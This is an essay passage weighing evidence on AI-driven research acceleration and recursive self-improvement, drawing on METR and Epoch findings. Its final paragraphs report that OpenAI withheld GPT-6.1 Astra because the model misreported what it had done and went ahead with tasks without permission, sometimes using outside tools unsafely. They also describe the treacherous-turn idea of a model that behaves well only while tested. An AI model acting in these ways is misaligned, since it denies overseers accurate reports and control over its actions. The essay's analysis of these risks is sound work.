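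METR's and Epoch's results can both be right because of the bottlenecks Thorstad described. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of the work, including more of the inventing and judging at which Epoch found it weak. A single doubling is also not an explosion, which needs gains that sustain themselves even as good ideas get harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Thorstad's doubts in the short run. But he had denied only that AI would multiply its intelligence many times over, not that it might get somewhat beyond its present level.

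METR has close ties to the AI safety movement, having grown out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded, so a critic might suspect its staff of finding what they feared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, reports that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration and were surprised by the result. This is some reassurance, but outsiders can't check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the removed evidence, and people's motives matter most when their work can't be checked. Measurement may also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities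 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Faster research is not dangerous in itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If AI research is speeding up, people will have less time to solve alignment, but the speedup does not show how hard the problem is or what a superintelligence would do if they failed.

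OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on alignment. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but Jain judged it not reliable enough.

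Yudkowsky assumed in 1996 that a more intelligent machine would also be a better one, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a small counterexample. One model does not establish a trend, and misreporting one's work is far less serious than killing everyone. Christiano could also cite the case in his favour, because OpenAI learned about the problem from tests on a system too weak to do much harm, and stopped. OpenAI could do so because the model behaved badly during testing. Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns a model that would behave well in the same tests, and OpenAI's results don't indicate whether its next model will be like that.
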